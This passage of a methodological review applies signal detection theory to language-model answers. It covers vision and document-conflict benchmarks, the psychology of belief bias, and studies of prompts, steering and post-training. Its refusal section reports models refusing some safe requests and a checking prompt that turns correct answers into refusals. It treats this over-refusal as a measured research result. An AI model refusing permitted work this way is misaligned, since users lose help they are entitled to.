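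These models date from early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5, one of eight models tested on ordinary and altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3 percent on the ordinary pictures and 46.7 percent on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, it gave the expected answer 51.3 percent of the time, and the other 2.0 percent of its responses were unclear or wrong in some other way. Sun and colleagues mentioned the usual fact before asking about the picture, which probably makes models rely on it more. They also mixed yes/no questions with other formats, so we can't convert these figures into E and P.

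A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so by itself it can't separate errors that match the model's prior from other errors. *CounterCount* (2026) instead uses multiple-choice and open-ended questions to test 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. It reports how often a model is right and, separately, how often it gives the usual count for an altered picture.

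A model that gives the expected answer may still have used the image. If a puma's legs are hard to make out, four is a sensible guess. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting solved examples before each question. For a question about a peacock's legs, the examples were pictures of other animals, each paired with the correct number of visible legs. Where possible, the examples had a balanced set of answers and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones.

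With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the model could detect many of the altered details it had previously got wrong. If the examples had merely taught it to give unusual answers, its accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen rather than risen. There was some sign of this in counting, where accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered pictures but fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones.

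But Vo and colleagues found that solved examples of altered pictures didn't help the models they tested. The two studies used different models and chose their examples differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

### Documents that contradict memory

Researchers often give a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training, then check which answer it gives. Early results varied widely. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the answer they had learned 47 percent of the time when the researchers swapped a name in a passage. Xie and colleagues, who wrote fluent passages to support the false answer, found in 2024 that models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The measured effect of evidence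 therefore depends on the documents as well as the model, and a clumsy edit can make a model seem less responsive to evidence than it is.

Lai and Huang (2026) ran a much larger test in *FutureBench*. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had a language model write three passages for each, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer, and one leaving the question open. They also asked each model every question without a passage. About half of the events happened before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end), and the rest happened after. In the main prompt, they warned the model that the passage could be wrong and told it to give whichever answer it believed.

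The table shows how often five models answered correctly from memory, and how often they gave the false answer after reading the false passage.

| Model | Correct from memory, older events | Gives the false answer, older events | Gives the false answer, recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 60% | 82.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
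| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 79.9% | 93.4% |

Remembering the right answers helped GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resist many false passages about older events. This benefit mostly disappeared on recent events, where no model got more than 10 percent right from memory. But knowledge alone doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-4.1-Mini knew almost as many of the answers as o4-mini, yet gave the false answer more than twice as often. The comparison between older and recent events is less certain, because the two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty.

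Lai and Huang count the historically true answer as right whatever the passage says, so following a false passage is a mistake in their test. The crossed design instead counts the answer that the evidence supports as right. So a high E is only good if the evidence deserves to be believed. On about half of the older questions, GPT-5.1 gave the true answer with both the true and the false passage, so its answers were correct even though they didn't change with the evidence.

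The instructions also matter a great deal. A second prompt told the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to use it as the main basis for the answer if so, and otherwise to decline to answer. With this prompt, o4-mini gave the false answer on 87.0 percent of the older questions, up from 33.9 percent. The rate rose by 60.4 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly from memory. A third prompt, which told it to trust its own knowledge over the passage, recovered 611 of the 707 correct answers it had lost, so the model still had the knowledge.

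The checking prompt also made models reject good evidence. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the true passage fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, and nearly all of the lost correct answers became refusals. Lai and Huang's questions were open-ended, and the results could have been different if the models had been forced to say yes or no.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) comes closer to the crossed design. It determines which facts each model gets right or wrong without a document, then pairs them with correct and incorrect documents, but omits the case where both the model and the document are wrong. We can therefore compare how a model answers when given a correct or an incorrect document only for facts it already knew, and we can't calculate E or P from the three remaining cells.

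### Measuring the prior

All of these designs depend on knowing the model's prior, but some benchmarks take it from a different model. The ConflictQA dataset, for example, stores a "memory answer" from GPT-4 for each question. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) points out that a newer model might answer differently. It therefore tests each model without evidence first and keeps only the questions on which that model does well enough.

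A single yes or no is a crude measure, because it treats a model that is barely inclined to yes the same as one that is certain. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use three ways of getting a probability:

- asking for a percentage
- asking how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true
- asking for a percentage several times, with some randomness in the output, to get a range of estimates

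They treat these probabilities as observable behaviour and don't assume that they match anything inside the model.

The wording of the prompt can change how accurate a model is without the image. When Asadi and colleagues left out the images without saying so, GPT-5.1 usually answered as if it could see them. When they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. Researchers often use this second kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss many of them. It isn't clear which prompt better measures the prior that affects answers when the image is present.

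Rewording the question can also shift a prior. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives ten examples in which the picture and the right answer stay the same while a rephrased question makes a competing wrong word less likely. In one, the prior probability of "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". These examples vary the prior while holding the evidence fixed, which is what P measures, but because they were hand-picked, they don't show how large P is on average. They also mean that a prior measured with one wording may not apply to a test that uses another.

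Withholding the evidence can miss a prior. If we ask whether there is a glove without showing the picture, the model has no information that the scene is a baseball game, so its answer won't reflect its prior for baseball games. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background from their altered pictures raised accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent on questions that were mostly about counting, which suggests that part of the prior came from the picture itself. To measure such a prior, one could show the picture with only the detail in question covered.

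Lai and Huang asked for one answer without a passage and counted both wrong answers and refusals as "unknown". This puts a model with a firm but false memory in the same group as one with no memory of the event. A single answer can also be a fluke. Suppose that 10 percent of the questions in each prior group belong in the other, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the crossed design, the imaginary model's measured P would fall from 0.35 to 0.28. Its E would stay at 0.55 because E averages over the two groups, so these errors cancel out.

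## Does a tendency to say yes or no change J?

Whether a tendency to say yes or no changes J depends on how the model produces its answers. If the evidence fixes some answers and the model guesses the rest, as in Peirce's mixture, J stays the same whether the guesses are mostly yes or mostly no. But a model may instead assess how strong the evidence for a yes is in each case, and say yes when that strength passes a threshold. J then falls if the threshold is too high or too low, even though the model can tell yes-cases from no-cases as well as before.

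### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory works with such graded evidence. A large glove in the foreground gives a lot of evidence for a yes, and a brown patch in the outfield gives a little, whether or not it is a glove. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. In the simplest version of the theory, the amounts of evidence in yes-cases and no-cases follow two normal distributions with the same spread, with a higher mean for yes-cases. The distributions overlap, so the model makes some mistakes wherever it puts the criterion.

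With H for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate, discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the centres of the two distributions. A positive c means that the model needs more evidence to say yes and so says it less often, and a negative c means the opposite.

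We can also go from d′ and c back to the two rates. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. As in the memory model of *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026),

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

and therefore

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In the table below, d′ is fixed at 2 and only the criterion changes. The yes-rates are for a test with equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases.

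| c | H | F | Yes-rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

J is largest when the criterion is at the midpoint. If the criterion is raised slightly, the model stops saying yes to cases whose evidence was just above the old criterion. When the criterion is above the midpoint, these cases make up a larger share of the yes-cases than of the no-cases, so H falls by more than F and J goes down. When it is below the midpoint, F falls by more than H and J goes up.

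A slight tendency to say yes or no lowers J very little. At c = 0.5, J is 0.06 below its maximum. At c = 1.5, J is 0.30, less than half its maximum, and someone who saw only that value might conclude that the model hardly used the evidence.

J can also stay the same while discriminability changes. Rates of 0.90 and 0.30 give a J of 0.60, and so do rates of 0.98 and 0.38. In the mixture, two models with these rates use the evidence equally often, but when they guess, the first says yes 75 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. In signal detection theory, d′ is 1.81 for the first model and 2.36 for the second. The second model discriminates better despite having more false positives, but it says yes too readily (its c is −0.87). With its criterion at the midpoint, its J would be 0.76.

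The value of c depends on the cases in the test as well as on the model. Dong and colleagues point out that benchmarks with yes/no labels don't share a common zero point. Suppose a test asks whether a picture contains a glove, and a researcher replaces pictures of kitchens with pictures of baseball games that lack one. The new no-cases give more evidence for yes on average, so the midpoint moves up and c goes down, even though the model still says yes at the same level of evidence.

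### ROC curves

A single yes/no test can't show which theory is right, because both can fit its two rates. To compare the theories, we need several pairs of rates from the same model, measured at different levels of its tendency to say yes. Plotting H against F for these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

A model that can't tell yes-cases from no-cases stays on the diagonal of this graph, where H equals F. J is the height of a point above the diagonal. In the mixture, a model that guesses yes more often moves along a straight line parallel to the diagonal, so its J doesn't change. In signal detection theory, a model that lowers its criterion moves along a bowed curve from the bottom left corner to the top right, so its J rises and then falls.

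Model B, from the worked example, has a true-positive rate (H) of 0.70 and a false-positive rate (F) of 0.10. The table shows the H that each theory predicts for Model B at other values of F.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate in the mixture | True-positive rate in signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
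| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Between false-positive rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the theories' predictions for J differ by at most about 0.03, which only a large test could detect. They differ much more when the model rarely says yes. In the mixture, the evidence settles 60 percent of the yes-cases however rarely the model guesses yes, whereas in signal detection theory, a model that avoids nearly all false positives must also answer no to many yes-cases.

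The mixture's line is parallel to the diagonal only if the evidence settles equal shares of yes-cases and no-cases. Otherwise the line is straight but has a different slope from the diagonal, so J changes with the guessing rate.

Researchers can get several points by changing what people expect or what they gain from each answer. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, say that people adjust their criterion too little in response, so the points end up too close together. More often, researchers ask people to rate their confidence, for example from 1, "very sure invalid", to 6, "very sure valid". They first count only a 6 as a yes, then a 5 or a 6, and so on, which gives five points from one experiment.

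For a language model, we can apply different thresholds to the probability it assigns to "yes". Cacioli built curves in a similar way, by sorting the log-probabilities of answers to factual questions into 20 bins.

But moving a threshold on confidence may not have the same effect as making someone more willing to say yes. Cacioli acknowledges that his curves come from confidence, not from an actual change in the criterion. This matters for choosing between the theories because, under the mixture, people need not be fully confident whenever the evidence settles an answer. If they sometimes report such an answer as a hunch, their confidence ratings trace a bowed curve even though their yes/no answers fit the mixture.

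### Unequal spreads

The evidence from yes-cases may vary more than the evidence from no-cases. For example, gloves range from obvious to nearly invisible, while most pictures without gloves may show about equally little sign of them. A researcher can check this by plotting z(H) against z(F), which turns the bowed curve into a straight line. The line's slope, s, is the standard deviation of the evidence from no-cases divided by that of the evidence from yes-cases.

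When s isn't 1, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates also depends on the criterion. Let the no-cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the yes-cases a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the criterion at 0.5 on this scale, the rates are 0.84 and 0.31, and d′ comes out at 1.5. With the criterion at 2, they are 0.50 and 0.02, and d′ comes out at 2.0. The distributions haven't moved. A measure called d_a avoids the problem by using both spreads:

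d_a = √2 × (difference between the means) / √(sum of the two variances)

Here d_a is 1.57 for either criterion. But estimating it requires s, and therefore more than one point on the ROC curve.

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (a setting that controls randomness in the output), with values as low as 0.52. Yes/no questions might not give the same result, because he compared right answers with wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that open-ended factual questions have no equivalent of a no-case.

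A low slope can also come from pooling. Trippas and colleagues imagine someone judging easy arguments, with a d′ of 3, and hard ones, with a d′ of 1, with equal spreads throughout. When analysed as one group, the valid arguments appear to have a spread of 1.32 and a mean of 1.88 instead of 2.

Pooling people who use different criteria causes another distortion. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people with a d′ of 1. The cautious one has hit and false-alarm rates of 0.31 and 0.07, and the lenient one has rates of 0.84 and 0.50. Their averaged rates give a d′ of only 0.76. The same would happen if a researcher pooled a model's answers to several prompts that changed its criterion. J has an advantage here because the J of the averaged rates is the average of the two Js.

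### The area under the curve, and rates of 0 or 1

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discriminability without assuming normal distributions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes-case gives stronger evidence for yes than a randomly chosen no-case. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that can't tell yes-cases from no-cases and 1 for one that always can. If the distributions are normal, the AUC equals Φ(d_a/√2), so a d′ of 2 with equal spreads corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

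A researcher can also estimate the AUC without any criterion by showing the model two pictures, one with a glove and one without, and asking which has the glove. In signal detection theory, the share of correct choices equals the AUC. The researcher has to switch the order of the pictures to balance out any preference for one position.

The AUC doesn't measure whether a model leans toward yes or no, so two models with the same AUC may need different corrections, as Cacioli notes. Computing the AUC also requires graded scores. If we have only yes/no answers and draw straight lines from the single ROC point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area underneath is (1 + J)/2. This equals balanced accuracy and depends on the criterion in the same way as J.

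If a model gives no false positives, z(F) is minus infinity and d′ is infinite. A common remedy, which Cacioli also uses, is Hautus's 1995 log-linear correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers in each class and 1 to the number of cases in that class. Suppose a model says yes to 48 of 80 yes-cases and none of 20 no-cases. The corrected d′ is 2.23, but it rises to 3.06 if a test ten times as large gives the same rates. J is 0.60 in both tests. When a rate is 0 or 1, d′ therefore means little without the number of cases.

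### Do believable conclusions make people reason worse?

Psychologists have argued for years about a difference in J, though they usually call it a difference in H − F. It comes from the experiments that cross the logic of a syllogism with the believability of its conclusion. One of the arguments was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable, but it doesn't follow. Trippas and colleagues give the rates at which people called such arguments valid in the 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues:

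| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| **Invalid argument** | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| **J** | 0.00 | 0.38 |

People seemed able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones only when they didn't believe the conclusion. Researchers proposed several explanations, including that people accept believable conclusions without checking them and that unbelievable conclusions make them search for counterexamples.

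In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that the effect these theories tried to explain didn't exist. H − F measures the ability to tell valid from invalid only if the ROC curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Dube and his colleagues asked people for confidence ratings and got bowed curves. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on about the same curve, with the believable ones further to the right. They concluded that people are more willing to accept a believable conclusion but no worse at telling whether it follows.

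*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reports the rates from one of these experiments. For believable conclusions, H was 0.86 and F was 0.61, so J was 0.25. For unbelievable conclusions, H was 0.68 and F was 0.32, so J was 0.36. Most of this gap could come from the criterion. If d′ had been 0.94 for both, as it was for unbelievable conclusions, the more lenient criterion for believable conclusions would alone have lowered J from 0.36 to 0.29. The remaining 0.04 disappears if the evidence from valid arguments is about 1.2 times as spread out as the evidence from invalid ones. But some choice of spreads will put any two such points on one curve, so the confidence ratings are also needed to support this explanation.

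The 1983 rates are harder to explain this way, because they give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. For both types of conclusion to fall on one curve, the evidence from valid arguments would have to be nearly twice as spread out as the evidence from invalid ones.

Neuroscientists who study belief bias compare accuracy when belief and logic agree with accuracy when they conflict. This amounts to measuring the prior effect, P. Rotello and Heit show that the two accuracies can be equal only if people say "valid" to believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often.

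They illustrate this with an experiment on abstract arguments, which were neither believable nor unbelievable. One group heard that 85 percent of the arguments were valid and another heard 15 percent, but the true figure was 50 percent for both. If we treat these expectations as beliefs, accuracy is 0.74 when expectation and logic agree and 0.44 when they conflict. This gap of 0.30 is larger than the 0.23 in the experiment with believable and unbelievable conclusions. A large P therefore shows that the prior moves the answers, but not that it makes people or models worse at using the evidence.

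Klauer and Kellen replied to Dube, Rotello and Heit in 2011. They argued that the ROC curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier experiments. They reported that a mixture model Klauer and colleagues had published in 2000 described the old data better. They concluded that belief bias is more than a willingness to say yes.

Trippas and colleagues later analysed 22 experiments in which a total of 993 people gave confidence ratings. They allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies, which earlier analyses had usually averaged over. The average d_a, which measures how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with wide intervals that overlapped almost completely. This is good evidence that, on average, a conclusion's believability has little effect on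 this ability.

Their analysis also weakened the case for unequal spreads. When they ignored differences between people, the evidence from valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions appeared 1.21 times as spread out as that from invalid ones. When they allowed for those differences, the ratio was 1.09 and its interval included 1. If the spreads are equal, researchers can calculate d′ from old yes/no data without confidence ratings, provided they account for differences between people.

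Trippas and colleagues then tested this without confidence ratings. They showed people two, three or four arguments at a time and asked them to pick either the only valid one or the only invalid one. If the spreads are equal, the two tasks should be equally hard, and they nearly were. With two arguments, people were right 64 percent of the time when picking the valid one and 60 percent when picking the invalid one. But a mixture with a straight line parallel to the diagonal also makes the tasks equally hard, so this result doesn't refute Klauer and Kellen.

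An average can also hide opposite effects. For one of the 22 experiments, Trippas and colleagues had scores on three trick questions that test whether people think past the obvious answer. Among the 111 people who got at least one right, d′ was 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.55 and 0.49. So believable conclusions seem to go with worse reasoning in some people, as the older theories held.

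Even a perfect ROC curve would not show why c changed. People may accept believable conclusions because they require less evidence for them. Or a believable conclusion may make every argument seem stronger, valid or not, which would shift both distributions up while the criterion stayed fixed. In the standard model, both explanations give the same rates.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to test whether belief changes people's criterion for saying yes or only makes arguments seem stronger. In one experiment, 38 students judged arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if belief only makes arguments seem stronger, each separate group should set its criterion to suit the arguments it sees,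 and the difference in yes-rates should disappear. The difference was about as large as when the same people saw both kinds, so they concluded that belief changes the criterion. But the groups may not have adjusted in this way. If students arrived with a fixed idea of how strong an argument must be, the same difference would appear even if believable arguments merely seemed stronger to them.

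## Do prompts and training change what models can tell apart, or only how readily they say yes?

Stephens and colleagues had to infer from yes-rates whether belief had changed their students' criterion. Researchers who study language models can intervene more directly by changing the instructions, the training or the internal activations, then measuring discriminability and the criterion again on the same cases. In four studies from 2026 that did this, the criterion usually changed more easily than discriminability, but training sometimes changed discriminability a great deal, and sometimes made it worse.

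### Telling a model to refuse

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how 72 system prompts changed the refusals of 13 models. They treated a refusal as a yes and an unsafe request as a yes-case, so a low criterion means the model refuses readily. The prompts came in eight families, including one that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, one that told it to answer directly, and one that told it to ask a question when the request was unclear. Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), some stated conditions, and some also said what to do in doubtful cases.

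The average c was 0.30 with prompts to refuse and 0.55 with prompts to answer, and it was lower with prompts to refuse in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the average, a model prompted to refuse would refuse 82 percent of unsafe requests and 7 percent of safe ones, compared with 74 and 4 percent for a model prompted to answer. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

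The prompt families differed somewhat in d′, which was 2.46 with prompts to answer directly and 2.25 with prompts to answer only when the evidence supported it. This difference affects J about as much as the change in criterion does. With c fixed at 0.43, the lower d′ reduces J by about 0.04, and with d′ fixed at 2.37, replacing prompts to answer with prompts to refuse raises J by about 0.05. The reason to say that prompts mainly change the criterion is therefore that this change was consistent across models. All of them became readier to refuse when told to, but the prompt families that gave the highest d′ varied from model to model.

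Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every response other than a refusal as a no. If a prompt makes a model ask what an unsafe request is for, or offer a safe alternative, the true-positive rate falls even though the model did nothing harmful. A small language model sorted the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105. Models could also have told many of the unsafe requests from the safe ones by style, because most of the unsafe requests came from a different benchmark. All the safe requests came from XSTest, which contains safe requests that look dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them, but two thirds of the unsafe requests came from HarmBench.

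The study's three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered. The main result held, with prompt family explaining 22 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in c and 6 percent of that in d′.

An instruction to be cautious doesn't always work this way. Cacioli, whose yes-cases are correct answers to factual questions, tried system prompts that encouraged caution or boldness. The cautious prompt lowered c by at most 0.11 and discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25. The results may differ because a prompt to refuse specifies the response that Gupta and Tanwisuth counted. Cacioli's criterion is instead a threshold on the probability of an answer the model wrote itself, and a new prompt can change what it writes.

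### Scoring the evidence by a rule

c depends on the mix of cases, so it is hard to compare across tests. Dong and colleagues tried to solve this problem with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. A rule gives each question an evidence score, which is the distance from the normal state before using the tool minus the distance afterwards. The right answer is yes when the score is above 0.

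For the humidifier example from earlier, the scores look like this:

| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Very dry room (2 steps too dry)** | +2, yes | −3, no |
| **Dangerously wet room (3 steps too wet)** | −2, no | +3, yes |

The rule also covers tools that do too much. An ice bath takes a slightly hot person from one step too hot to one step too cold, so the score is 0 and the right answer is no.

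Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's yes-rate at each score:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope, a, shows how sharply the yes-rate rises with the evidence, so it serves as the measure of discriminability. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the model says yes half the time. A model that follows the rule without bias has a τ of about 0, and one with a positive τ says yes too rarely. For Qwen3-32B, a is 0.58 and τ is 0.14, so the fitted curve gives a yes-rate of 75 percent at a score of +2 and 22 percent at −2.

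Across 44 open models (those whose weights anyone can download), larger models in a family usually had steeper slopes. The slope also predicted d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The crossing point was positive in 18 of the 21 models for which Dong and colleagues could estimate it well, so most of these models were too reluctant to say yes. Part of this reluctance is a preference for the word "no", which the next section covers. Size didn't determine the crossing point, since two equally large releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

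A model's crossing point is a poor predictor of its behavior on other tasks. The correlation between crossing point and c was close to 0 on three of the four other benchmarks, and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models. A model that rarely says yes to humidifiers may therefore call software tools very often.

The yes-rates also depended on the sign of the evidence but hardly at all on its size. They rose sharply between scores of −1 and 0 and were nearly flat on either side. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The models accepted slight overshoots, such as the ice bath, about as often as helpful actions. Every question with a score of 0 describes a slight overshoot, so the data can't show whether the models or the rule put the boundary in the wrong place.

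Peirce's mixture would predict these two flat levels, with one yes-rate when the evidence favours yes and another when it doesn't. The levels don't refute signal detection theory, because the rule's score isn't the model's internal evidence. The question conveys the size of the problem only through the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously", which may make little difference to that evidence. But the flat levels make the crossing point hard to interpret. In 9 of the 21 models the yes-rate never reached one half, so the crossing point came from the fitted curve, not from the answers.

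The crossing point also mixes the criterion with discriminability. Dong and colleagues found that it almost exactly follows

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′

A model with a c of 0.5 would have a crossing point of 0.7 if its d′ were 2, and 3.1 if its d′ were 0.5. Some of the drift toward zero in larger models therefore comes from better discrimination.

### Moving the criterion inside the model

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. To find the vector, Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would say yes on FLIPACT. They then applied the vector on When2Call, where they had found two models with almost the same J, one that often called the tool and one that seldom did. Steering raised the rate at which the second model, gemma-2-9b, called the tool from 24 to 29 percent of the examples. For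 one of the Mistral-Small-24B releases, the rate rose from 37 to 55 percent, and c fell from 0.39 to −0.13.

But Dong and colleagues set each model's steering strength by finding the lowest criterion that kept d′ within 25 percent of its original value, so their method partly ensured that d′ would stay roughly constant. Steering was also less reliable than the best cases suggest. It moved the criterion significantly toward acting in 11 of 16 models, and the effect passed both checks against other vectors in only 4 of those 11.

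Dong and colleagues also made the change permanent by training four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies on half of the FLIPACT questions. On the other half, the crossing point of Qwen3-8B fell from +2.33 to −2.11, and the crossing points of the other three also fell. None of the slopes changed significantly, though they could rule out a change of more than 0.12 for only two models. Because they had chosen steered copies whose discriminability stayed about the same, this shows that training can move the criterion alone, but not that ordinary training does.

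By contrast, training the same four models on the right answers raised their slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2, from starting values between 0.36 and 0.75, and moved their crossing points close to zero. The models got much better at FLIPACT, but the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Changes on those benchmarks went in different directions, and training on shuffled answers produced equally large changes.

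### Answers that point the wrong way

Most language models go through post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into an assistant. *Represented but misread* examines how post-training affects discriminability in six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

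Here d′ measures how well a model's relative preference for the answer "AI" ranks AI texts above human ones, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives d′ for the same prompt before and after post-training.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
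| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Many of these values are negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper segments. Given one random AI segment and one random human segment, it would rate the human one as more AI-like about 76 percent of the time. Changing the criterion affects how many texts a model calls AI, but not which texts it rates as more AI-like, so it can't produce a negative d′.

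Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average decline persisted across three versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three. In 8 of the 14 declines in the table, d′ ended further from zero than it began, so post-training made the answers more informative about authorship, but in the wrong direction.

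The models' internal activations contained information that distinguishes AI texts from human ones. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on those activations, had a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries, measured on texts not used in training. A classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well. But the probes had an advantage over the models because they learned from labelled texts of the same kind, while the models had to judge without such examples.

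That seems to be where they went wrong. Most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing in the chat messages, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs than the human ones. The right signs also differ between kinds of text. Some probes trained on newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model can therefore use the same signs of AI writing consistently and have a positive d′ on one collection and a negative one on another.

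A training experiment supports this explanation. Versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some also trained on about 2,000 authorship judgments on news articles. Correct labels gave a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while random labels gave a d′ close to 0 on both. On the chat messages, d′ was −0.58 with correct labels and −0.21 with random labels. The model trained on correct labels had learned what AI news looks like and applied it to chat messages, where it didn't fit. The experiment doesn't explain the original decline, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

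Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, d′ was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, it rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the latter being the highest value the test allowed. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly before and after. The activations of these two base models suggest that they tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already judged the statements perfectly.

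To test whether post-training changes what a model extracts from the text or only how the answer uses it, the study swapped activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions. For authorship in OLMo 2 and Apertus, from about the middle layers onward, swapping the activations at the text itself made no difference, while swapping those at the question and answer cue after it transferred most or all of the change. This suggests that post-training changed how the answer uses the text. For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, moving the fine-tuned activations at the statement into the base model at one of the earlier layers transferred 82 percent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement, as well as how it answers.

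### Being told how common AI texts are

Psychologists often test signal detection theory by telling people how common yes-cases are, which should change the criterion but not d′. *Represented but misread* did the same by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI.

Raising the percentage from 20 to 80 made the models answer "AI" more readily in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the measured criterion, c, couldn't change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both percentages. Across all 72, c changed by an average of 1.19. d′ changed much less, by an average of 0.14, and in no consistent direction. But d′ was only approximately constant, since the 95 percent interval for its change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, and only about 4 would be expected by chance. A shift of 0.14 is also large enough to matter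 when the effect of post-training is only 0.34.

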